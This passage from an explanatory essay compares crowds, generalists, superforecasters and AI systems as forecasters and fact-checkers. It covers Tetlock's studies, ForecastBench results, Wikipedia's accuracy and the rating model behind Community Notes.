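If the four people who guessed 70, 90, 130 and 150 in the earlier example see each other's guesses, and each moves halfway towards the average of the others (a = ½), the guesses bunch together but their mean stays at 110. If the person who guessed 90 has good reason to be confident and refuses to move, the other guesses become about 97, 117 and 123, and the mean falls to about 107, closer to the true 100. Social influence improves the mean if the people who move less know more, but does harm if they are just stubborn.

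However, decentralised networks are not always best. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Decentralised influence worked better when the first guesses were spread fairly evenly around a centre. When a few people had guessed wildly high, as in Zurich, groups with more centralised influence did better. A few such guesses can badly distort a plain average, but the person at the centre of a network is unlikely to have made one of them. An organiser could also deal with them by using the median.

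### Diverse groups and groups of the best

Groups can also search for a solution together instead of pooling finished answers. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a model of this and concluded that "diversity trumps ability", where diversity means different ways of working on a problem. Their problem solvers resemble the walker in the fog, but each can only take steps of a few fixed lengths. Members of a group take turns, each starting from the highest point so far, until nobody can find a higher one.

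A weaker problem solver can be a better teammate than a stronger one. Suppose people are looking for the highest point on a path with heights 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 9 and 6, starting from the left and moving only when a step takes them higher. Ann, who moves one place at a time, gets stuck at 5, and Ben, who moves four places at a time, gets stuck at 4. Two people like Ann would still get stuck at 5, but Ben can move from there to the 9. In Hong and Page's simulations, teams of randomly picked solvers did better on average than teams of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers tended to use similar steps and get stuck in the same places.

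Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random group of solvers, drawn from a large enough pool, will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best individuals. They assumed that no solver always finds the highest point, that wherever one solver gets stuck below it, some other solver can find a way up, and that a few technical conditions hold.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), called their arguments fundamentally flawed and the theorem false as stated and trivial once corrected. A very large pool contains many copies of every kind of solver, so the group of "the best" consists of copies of a single solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The random group contains every kind of solver, so by assumption it never gets stuck. Thompson also thought that the random teams in the simulations succeeded because of randomness, which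 often helps a search, and not because of diversity.

The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulations, and that random selection was only the way the diverse teams were formed. Page (2021) stresses that the result applies only to hard problems and to solvers with different methods. He also cites Jon Kleinberg and Maithra Raghu, who showed that for some team tasks, no test of individuals can identify a nearly optimal team. This claim is more defensible than the original slogan. It gives a reason not to fill a research team with the ten highest scorers on one exam, but it doesn't show that ten random people would do better.

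The simulations also leave out much of what makes someone an expert. The heights in them are random, so knowing one part of the landscape doesn't help a solver predict the rest. When Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues made the landscape smoother in 2019, teams of the best solvers could outperform other teams. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that expertise develops where the world is regular. Every solver in the model can also recognise a higher point on reaching it, but patients on a forum often can't tell a better diagnosis from a worse one, so a correct suggestion may not help them.

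### When the majority is wrong

Some questions mislead most people in the same direction. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* defines a question as tricky if people are likely to answer it confidently but wrongly, and reports that a group's final accuracy depended heavily on how tricky the question was. Giving confident people more weight won't help on such questions, because the people who are wrong are confident too.

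In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find the right answer when only a minority knows it. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their examples is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is the state's largest and most famous city. Suppose 65 out of 100 people say yes and predict, on average, that 80% of the group will agree. The other 35 say no. They know about Harrisburg but realise that many people don't, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 70 = 76.5%. Only 65% said yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and the rule picks it.

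To see why this works, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but only 65% do because it isn't. People who know both figures but aren't certain whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict a yes vote somewhere in between. In either case, the true answer gets more votes than predicted, even if it loses the vote.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. The rule needs a minority who know the answer and also understand why others will get it wrong. If nobody in the crowd has heard of Harrisburg, the rule cannot identify it as Pennsylvania's capital. People must also predict honestly, which they may not do once they know that their predictions can change the result.

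### Questions that suit a crowd

Crowds do best when a question has a definite answer and many people each know something different about it. The organiser should collect answers before people see one another's, since people who answer in turn may copy those before them. Forecasting teams work on questions with definite answers, because they can check their predictions against events. To deal with errors that volunteers tend to share, Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, looks for agreement between volunteers who usually disagree.

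Crowd members who care about the result may also try to manipulate it. Under averaging, a person who thinks the others are too low can exaggerate and pull the answer up. Dietrich and List show that when the crowd is estimating a single quantity, taking the median removes this incentive, because someone already above the median gains nothing by going higher. Absurd guesses also have little effect on the median.

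Linked questions are harder for a crowd. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's figures are consistent, but the group's medians are not. The median output per worker (€106,000) times the median number of workers (26 million) is €2,756 billion, but the median total is €2,900 billion. The group can take medians for the first two quantities and calculate the total from them, but somebody has to decide which quantities are basic, and that takes expertise in a subject like climate or the economy, where everything affects everything else.

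How well a patients' forum answers a question can depend on what is asked. If a woman asks whether her sore throat is bacterial, forty people read the same short description, see each other's replies and cannot examine her throat. Their answers may be no more informative than those of two or three independent judges. If she asks members how long their own sore throats lasted, each person reports a separate case, and the median could be more informative than one doctor's recollection. Even then, people who recovered in two days may never have joined the forum, and their absence would make the median too high however many members replied.

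## Who predicts events best: specialists, trained amateurs or AI?

Forecasts of public events are a good way to test experts against their substitutes, because the outcomes eventually become known. A researcher can ask a professor, a hobbyist and a chatbot how likely a central bank is to cut interest rates in September, then compare their answers with what the bank did.

The comparison needs a way to score probabilities. The most common is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

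Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone gives the rate cut a 70% chance. If the bank cuts rates, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if they report 70%. Saying 100% to look decisive worsens it to 0.30, and saying 50% to be cautious worsens it to 0.25. A single score means little, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten, so researchers average over many questions. They also need to compare people on the same questions or adjust for difficulty, because anyone can score well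 on near-certainties.

### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) writes that this made Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock began collecting forecasts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

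The study ran for almost two decades and gathered about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Almost all had postgraduate training and about half had doctorates. They typically gave the probability of each of three possible outcomes, such as a country's military spending rising, falling or staying about the same. They answered questions inside and outside their own specialties.

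On average, the forecasters were about as accurate as someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance. Simple rules, such as predicting that the recent trend would continue, did clearly better, and statistical models did better still. Specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than well-informed people from other fields. They were also overconfident. About 15% of the outcomes they called impossible or nearly impossible happened.

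Tetlock's study found two groups of experts. Those who explained everything with one big idea predicted worst, especially on long-range questions in their own field. Those who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did slightly better than random guessing. Forecasts were also better over a year or so than over five. People often summarise the study by saying that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but that describes the average of both groups. Tetlock used the joke too, and later regretted how people took it.

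The "non-specialists" in the comparison were highly educated professionals who followed the news. Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, who were given a short summary of the facts and did much worse than the experts. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out in 2007 that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find too easy, where they would most clearly beat the public. The study therefore suggests that knowledge helps a political forecaster up to about the level of a careful newspaper reader and adds little after that, not that anyone's guess is as good as an expert's.

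Politics is also a poor setting for developing reliable intuition by Kahneman and Klein's standards, because feedback is slow and each crisis differs from the last. Tetlock's experts had rarely had to give probabilities or find out how accurate their predictions were. His next project tested whether people could improve by doing both.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament for university teams. The tournament had about 500 questions, mostly about events in the next few months, such as whether a government would fall or a country would test a missile. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team called the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers, few of them specialists in the subjects of the questions.

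The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to measure the effects of training and teamwork. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reported the main results in *Superforecasting* (2015).

| Method | What the project did | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Taught volunteers for about an hour to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for common biases | About 10% |
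| Teams | Let volunteers share information and criticise each other's reasoning online | About 23% over people working alone, in the first year |
| Selection | Put the top 2% into elite teams for the following year | About 50% over their own first-year accuracy |

A base rate is how often something happens in similar cases. To estimate the chance that a president will lose office this year, a forecaster might first count how often presidents in comparable countries lose office in a given year, then adjust for the latest news.

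The project called its top 2% superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed in the top group a year later, whereas almost all would have dropped out if they had just been lucky. Their improvement in elite teams is harder to interpret than the other gains, because the project didn't assign superforecaster status at random. They had good teammates, and they may also have worked harder after receiving the title.

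The project then combined the forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and pushed the resulting average p away from 50% with a formula like this:

adjusted forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. This adjustment makes sense when people have different evidence. If one person says 70% because of a poll and another says 70% because of a leaked memo, someone who knew about both would be more confident than either. If both people have read the same poll, the adjustment makes the forecast too extreme.

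Using all these methods together, the project beat IARPA's control group, a simple average of other volunteers' forecasts, by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the competing teams.

A more famous claim is that superforecasters did 30% better than intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. The consultancy Arb Research traced this figure in 2022 and concluded that much of the gap came from how each side combined its forecasts. The analysts had traded in an internal prediction market, and a similar market among the project's volunteers did about as well. That is still impressive for amateurs using public sources, but it suggests that they roughly matched the specialists rather than beat them.

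### Prices as forecasts

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts on future events. If a contract pays $1 when a party wins an election and sells for 60 cents, the price implies a chance of about 60%. A trader who believes the chance is 75% expects to make 15 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who know more, or think they do, can stake more money, so the market gives more weight to confident traders without an organiser having to choose the weights.

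Market prices and other collective forecasts are hard to beat. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about one million questions and contracts on four platforms found that events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. This match between forecasts and frequencies, called calibration, is only part of accuracy, because a forecaster who gives every candidate in a five-way race a 20% chance is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict the winner.

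### AI on ForecastBench

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems forecast events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so they can't rely on remembering the answers. In 2024 superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best language model. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up.

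Half of the questions in each round are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market" questions, taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. Those are easier for a machine, which can quickly look up long data series and calculate base rates. In July a system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

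Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. This is more like the Good Judgment Project's teams and combined forecasts than like a single forecaster.

The institute's tests could not rule out equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one, in the direction tested, if the two sides were equally good. Equal skill would tend to produce high values, but high values can also mean that there are too few data to reveal a gap. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

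Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed even that. The company, which grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its main complaint was that the human forecasts in the comparison stopped in July 2024. The AI systems kept improving and answered new questions, while a statistical adjustment for difficulty replaced the missing human forecasts. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable over time.

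Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their forecasts. This is a serious objection, because teamwork had considerably improved accuracy in the project's own experiments. But the benchmark also helps the humans by using their median forecast, which is usually more accurate than one member's forecast. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that comparing a crowd of people with a single AI model seemed unfair to the AI. This complaint applies less to Cassi, which combines several models.

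The third objection was that AI models may just copy market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, so it may have added almost nothing to them.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines this question using more than 423,000 forecasts. The benchmark's Brier Index converts the Brier score to a scale where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns about 50. Someone who repeated the displayed price would score about 70.9, and three-quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so both seem to have added information beyond the price.

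The human forecasters had also seen the market price. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Copying therefore casts doubt on many AI entries but is a poor reason to dismiss the closest contest. The small human sample is a bigger problem, since only 57 of the market questions that the 39 superforecasters answered had resolved by August 2026. Cassi had also answered none of the same questions.

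Good Judgment preferred a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but this is weak evidence of better judgement, because a forecaster who rounded every 92% chance up to 100% would also be right 92% of the time, and would get the worst possible Brier score the rest of the time.

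The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, but no results were public by early December. New forecasts would fix the problem of the old baseline, although they would not address Good Judgment's other objections if the superforecasters again worked alone.

### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest in which ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records, answer some of the same questions as AI bots during the same season. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts.

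| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals were equally accurate. The score is logarithmic and depends on the probability each team gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave the right answer to a yes-or-no question a 70% probability, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and −0.26 means they gave it 69.8%.

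*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so equally good teams could easily differ by that much by chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot, down from nine in the spring.

Combining all 274 bots produced a score of −12.08, far worse than the ten best. Averaging helps when errors cancel, but weak bots that rely on similar models and news searches probably make many of the same mistakes. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots did better than the top bot alone, and teams of thirty or more did worse than the best ten. Someone who wants an AI forecast should therefore pick a few systems with good records. Finding them requires scoring past forecasts, which is also how superforecasters are identified.

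Open contests show similar results. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argued that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks it is close. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but says these placings are more like exhibition results than a strict head-to-head test.

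He attributes this to people often using judgement in place of research that nobody has time to do. An AI agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. A generalist with such a tool has many of the facts that only a regional specialist would once have known.

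### When subject knowledge helps

Generalists have done badly at forecasting AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

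| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

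The last forecast was the median answer of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, so knowing the field did not prevent huge errors. Some specialists erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own detailed scenario of rapid progress and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

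Todd's comparison is informal. It covers a fairly small number of questions and does not score all the forecasters on a common measure. The questions are closely linked, so a single surprise about the speed of AI progress could make most of the forecasts wrong at once. People who choose to work on AI may also expect more from it, and during a period of fast progress optimists will look accurate whether or not they understand the technology better.

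In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared the groups more directly. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups were badly wrong, but the specialists did better, with a Brier score of about 0.84 against the superforecasters' 0.95 (lower is better).

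The superforecasters' usual method may explain part of this. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time." That is sound advice for predicting whether a government will fall this month, but it works badly for something that grows several-fold each year. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether AI's recent acceleration would last, so many of his forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new.

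Subject knowledge should therefore matter most when the past is a poor guide and a specialist can see why. For example, an engineer may know that a method that worked on small models is about to be used on much larger ones. When there are many similar past cases, a careful generalist or a machine can look up the base rate.

### Questions that tournaments leave out

Forecasting tournaments need questions that will have a clear answer by a fixed date, usually within months. Decision-makers more often want to know what will happen if they choose one option over another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and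 were preparing a new test.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a severe storm has a 20% chance of hitting a town. The mayor declares an emergency in 90% of severe storms and 5% of other cases. A severe storm causes major damage 50% of the time after a declaration and 60% of the time without one, and nothing else causes major damage. An accurate forecaster will then give major damage a 41% chance if the mayor declares an emergency and a 1.5% chance if she doesn't. Declarations reduce the damage, but a reader might conclude from these forecasts that they are disastrous. The forecasts differ so much because the mayor usually declares an emergency when a severe storm is coming and rarely does otherwise.

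One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each combination of factors that affect both the decision and the outcome, such as whether there is a storm. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for AI. Somebody still has to know which factors to include. Nobody can check the forecasts against each other in the real world, because the town can't repeat the day with a different decision. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

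De Neufville adds that a probability alone is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances. AI may help because it can answer follow-up questions cheaply, whereas a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. But the Brier score does not measure the quality of explanations, so a high leaderboard rank is not evidence that a system's reasons are good.

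Forecasting also depends on someone choosing which questions to ask. Early in 2023, a forecaster could have done very well on questions about the next American interest rate decision without considering whether depositors were about to flee Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed that March. A specialist in bank balance sheets was more likely to raise that question, but would have earned no credit for doing so in ForecastBench or the Metaculus tournaments, because the organisers supply the questions.

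## Can volunteers replace professional editors and fact-checkers?

Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but people who write encyclopaedias or check rumours seldom get such a clear answer, and their readers can't easily check the work. Publishers long dealt with this by paying specialists to write and editors to check. Wikipedia and X's Community Notes give both jobs to unpaid volunteers who need no qualifications.

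### From Nupedia to Wikipedia

Wikipedia began as a side project of Nupedia, an encyclopaedia that experts were supposed to write. The internet entrepreneur Jimmy Wales launched Nupedia in March 2000, with the philosopher Larry Sanger as editor-in-chief. Nupedia preferred authors with doctorates and put every article through seven steps, including a specialist's review, an open review and two rounds of copy-editing. In January 2001 Wales and Sanger opened Wikipedia, where anyone could write or change an article immediately, as a source of drafts for Nupedia. Wikipedia gained about 20,000 articles in its first year. When Nupedia closed in 2003, only about 25 of its articles had passed all seven steps. The English edition of Wikipedia now has more than seven million articles.

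Volunteers check Wikipedia articles after publication, and correcting an error depends on someone noticing it. In May 2005 an anonymous user wrote that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been suspected of involvement in the murders of John and Robert Kennedy. The claim was false, and nobody removed it for about four months.

That December the journal *Nature* published the best-known comparison of Wikipedia with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Its news staff chose scientific topics that both encyclopaedias covered and sent each pair of articles to a specialist, without revealing which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, the specialists listed 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article against three. They also found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia, such as misunderstandings of important concepts.

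Britannica called the study "fatally flawed". It complained that *Nature* had sent reviewers fragments of some articles and then counted the missing material as omissions. One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids. Britannica also pointed out that Wikipedia had about a third more errors, so the two weren't equally accurate. *Nature* stood by its results and replied that the reviewers hadn't known which encyclopaedia they were reading. That rules out favouritism, but the fragments may still have inflated Britannica's error count. Even so, Wikipedia was less than five years old and had come fairly close to the accuracy of Britannica, which was founded in 1768, at least in science.

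Later studies suggest that Wikipedia leaves things out more often than it gets them wrong. In 2014 Jona Kräenbring and colleagues compared its articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks. They found that 99.7% of the information was accurate, but the articles contained about 84% of what the textbooks did. In 2025 Sina Semnani and colleagues at Stanford used language models to search the whole English edition for contradictions, and estimated that at least 3.3% of its facts conflict with another fact elsewhere in it. The error rate could be higher, because this method can't find a mistake that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

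Volunteers can reach this standard without being experts because Wikipedia doesn't ask them to decide what is true. Its rules require a reliable published source for any claim that someone might challenge, and forbid editors to add their own discoveries. In 2012 Philip Roth tried to correct an article's account of what had inspired his novel *The Human Stain*. An administrator replied that Wikipedia needed a secondary source, even though Roth was the greatest authority on his own work. Roth then published an open letter in the *New Yorker*, which editors could cite. The rule can look absurd in such a case, but it spares volunteers from working out who is an expert. It also means Hardwig's chain of reliance ends outside Wikipedia, with the researchers and journalists whose work its articles cite.

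In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia without volunteer editors. It started with about 885,000 articles, written by xAI's AI model, Grok. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared it with Wikipedia soon afterwards in *What Did Elon Change?* They found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer, but that many derived closely from Wikipedia's. Grokipedia also cited far more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of links to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. A bad source doesn't prove that an article is wrong, and xAI may have improved the site since. But at least in its first version, Grokipedia still depended on Wikipedia's volunteers because it reused their work.

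### Laypeople and fact-checkers on the same headlines

Fact-checkers often deal with rumours so new that nobody has published anything reliable about them. *Scaling Up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds* (Jennifer Allen, Antonio Arechar, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2021) tested whether laypeople could do this work, using 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online rated the articles' accuracy after reading only the headlines and opening sentences.

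The researchers then averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When a group had somewhere between ten and twenty members, its average agreed with the fact-checkers' average about as well as one fact-checker agreed with another.

This is an impressive result for people who did no research, but the standard they had to match was fairly low, because two fact-checkers' ratings correlated at only about 0.62. The comparison also slightly favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's rating. If every pair correlates at 0.62, one fact-checker should correlate with the average of the other two at about 0.69.

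Allen and colleagues also chose the articles, balanced the groups and collected the ratings separately. Volunteers on a social network choose what to rate and can see which side a post helps. In 2022 Allen, Rand and Cameron Martel found that early users of X's system tended to flag posts by people on the other political side and to rate those people's notes as unhelpful, so a workable system had to account for partisanship.

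### How Community Notes decides what to show

X, then called Twitter, began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful.

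A simple majority vote would let the larger political side publish whatever it liked. X instead uses a model that tries to separate the quality of a note from the politics of the people rating it. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, explain the terms:

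- μ is a baseline, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who likes almost every note.
- iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everything else.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction if the two are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

Raters don't have to declare their politics, because the model infers their viewpoints from past ratings. X chooses all the model's numbers together so that its predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible. It repeats this every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters (Laprevotte 2026, *Needs More Ratings*).

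Suppose twelve people rate two notes. Eight of them have a viewpoint of +1 and four have a viewpoint of −1. They are all equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and the baseline is 0.3. Each person rates each note either helpful or not helpful.

| | Helpful ratings from the eight | Helpful ratings from the four | Total | Viewpoint term fₙ | Helpfulness iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 6 | 3 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 0.45 |
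| Note B | 8 | 1 | 9 of 12 | 0.375 | 0.325 |

Both notes have nine helpful ratings. Three-quarters of the raters on each side liked note A, so its viewpoint term is zero and its helpfulness is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. Note B's average rating was 1 on one side and 0.25 on the other. Solving 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.25 gives a helpfulness, iₙ, of 0.325. Much of the support for note B came from having more raters on its side, and the viewpoint term, fₙ, accounts for that part.

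Under the current rule, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint term between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass other tests, such as having enough helpful ratings compared with unhelpful ones. Since late 2025, a second model has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings, once the main model has evaluated them.

Note A would pass on the numbers in the table, but the real model is more cautious. When X fits it, large values carry a penalty, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint. Laprevotte calculates that this is like giving every new note about nine extra ratings that are no better than the baseline. After k real ratings, the score is roughly

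score = raw helpfulness × k / (k + 9)

Note A's score is therefore about 0.45 × 12/21 = 0.26, and it would need around 72 ratings of the same quality to reach 0.40. If all twelve people had rated it helpful, its raw helpfulness would be 0.7 and its score would just reach 0.40. The penalty stops a few friends from publishing a note, but it also holds back good notes that few people have seen.

The model also assumes that people disagree along a single line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X keeps it to one dimension "to avoid overfitting", meaning fitting chance patterns. One dimension may be enough for American politics, but in a country divided by religion, language and ethnicity at once, two groups who differ on the measured line could agree on a falsehood about a third group. The Oversight Board, which Facebook's owner, Meta, set up to review its decisions about content, describes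 this danger in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*.

The notes that opponents agree on seem to be good. In a study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Agreement doesn't prove that a note is true, though, since opponents can share a mistake.

### Few notes, and late ones

Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 and found that X displayed only 10.0% of them. Of those, 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. A note attracts many more ratings once it is public, and raters who usually disagree with its writer then tend to vote it down. Notes on posts about health or politics, and on posts by influential users, were especially likely to disappear. A note's status can keep changing for two weeks, so a newly displayed note is less final than a published article.

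Some notes go unpublished because too few people rate them. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 unpublished notes that failed only on the helpfulness score. A third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings after the first day from contributors whose ratings count in the model.

The notes that do appear arrive an average of 26 hours after the post, when most of the people who will ever see the post have already seen it. Studies have found that a note reduces later resharing by 45% to 62%, but a study of the programme's introduction found only a limited effect on how much attention misleading posts received overall. These findings can both be true because a note can't prevent shares made before it appears.

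Professional fact-checkers are slow too. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check came out four days after a false story first appeared. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 26 hours, because a story may circulate for days before anyone posts the version that gets a note, but it gives no reason to think professionals would be faster.

Publishing notes sooner can make cheating easier. Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings are stronger in every respect than those of several notes X has already published. In a test on past data, adding this rule to X's existing ones would have published 39% more notes. But five established accounts working together could have pushed through 17.7% of the notes they targeted, compared with 4.0% under X's existing rules.

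### Where volunteers get their facts

A volunteer who writes that a photograph is old, or that a vaccine claim is false, usually needs someone else's evidence. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) analysed the links in 664,000 English notes and found that at least 5% cited a professional fact-checker. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. Notes on posts tied to a conspiracy theory or another broad story were about twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es reported in 2025 that fact-checkers were the third most cited source in notes, after X and Wikipedia, and that notes citing them were more likely to appear.

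Borenstein and colleagues found that 93% of helpful notes did not link to a professional fact-check, so their conclusion that successful notes rely heavily on professional fact-checking is stronger than their figures support. Some of those writers may have read a fact-check without citing it, but many notes don't need one. For example, anyone can show that a picture of a burning house comes from a 2019 fire in Atlanta by linking to the local news report.

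Volunteers' wider dependence on professionals is much clearer. In an earlier study that Borenstein and colleagues cite, 55% of the links went to news websites and 18% to research. Without fact-checkers, notes about health scares and conspiracy theories would probably suffer most, because a volunteer can't investigate those in an evening. Losing reporters and scientists as well would leave volunteers with few sources to link to.

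### After Meta dropped its fact-checkers

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace independent fact-checkers in the United States with community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. By September 2026 the system had more than 1.4 million contributors and had published over 50,000 notes. Meta then began testing it in 16 Latin American countries.

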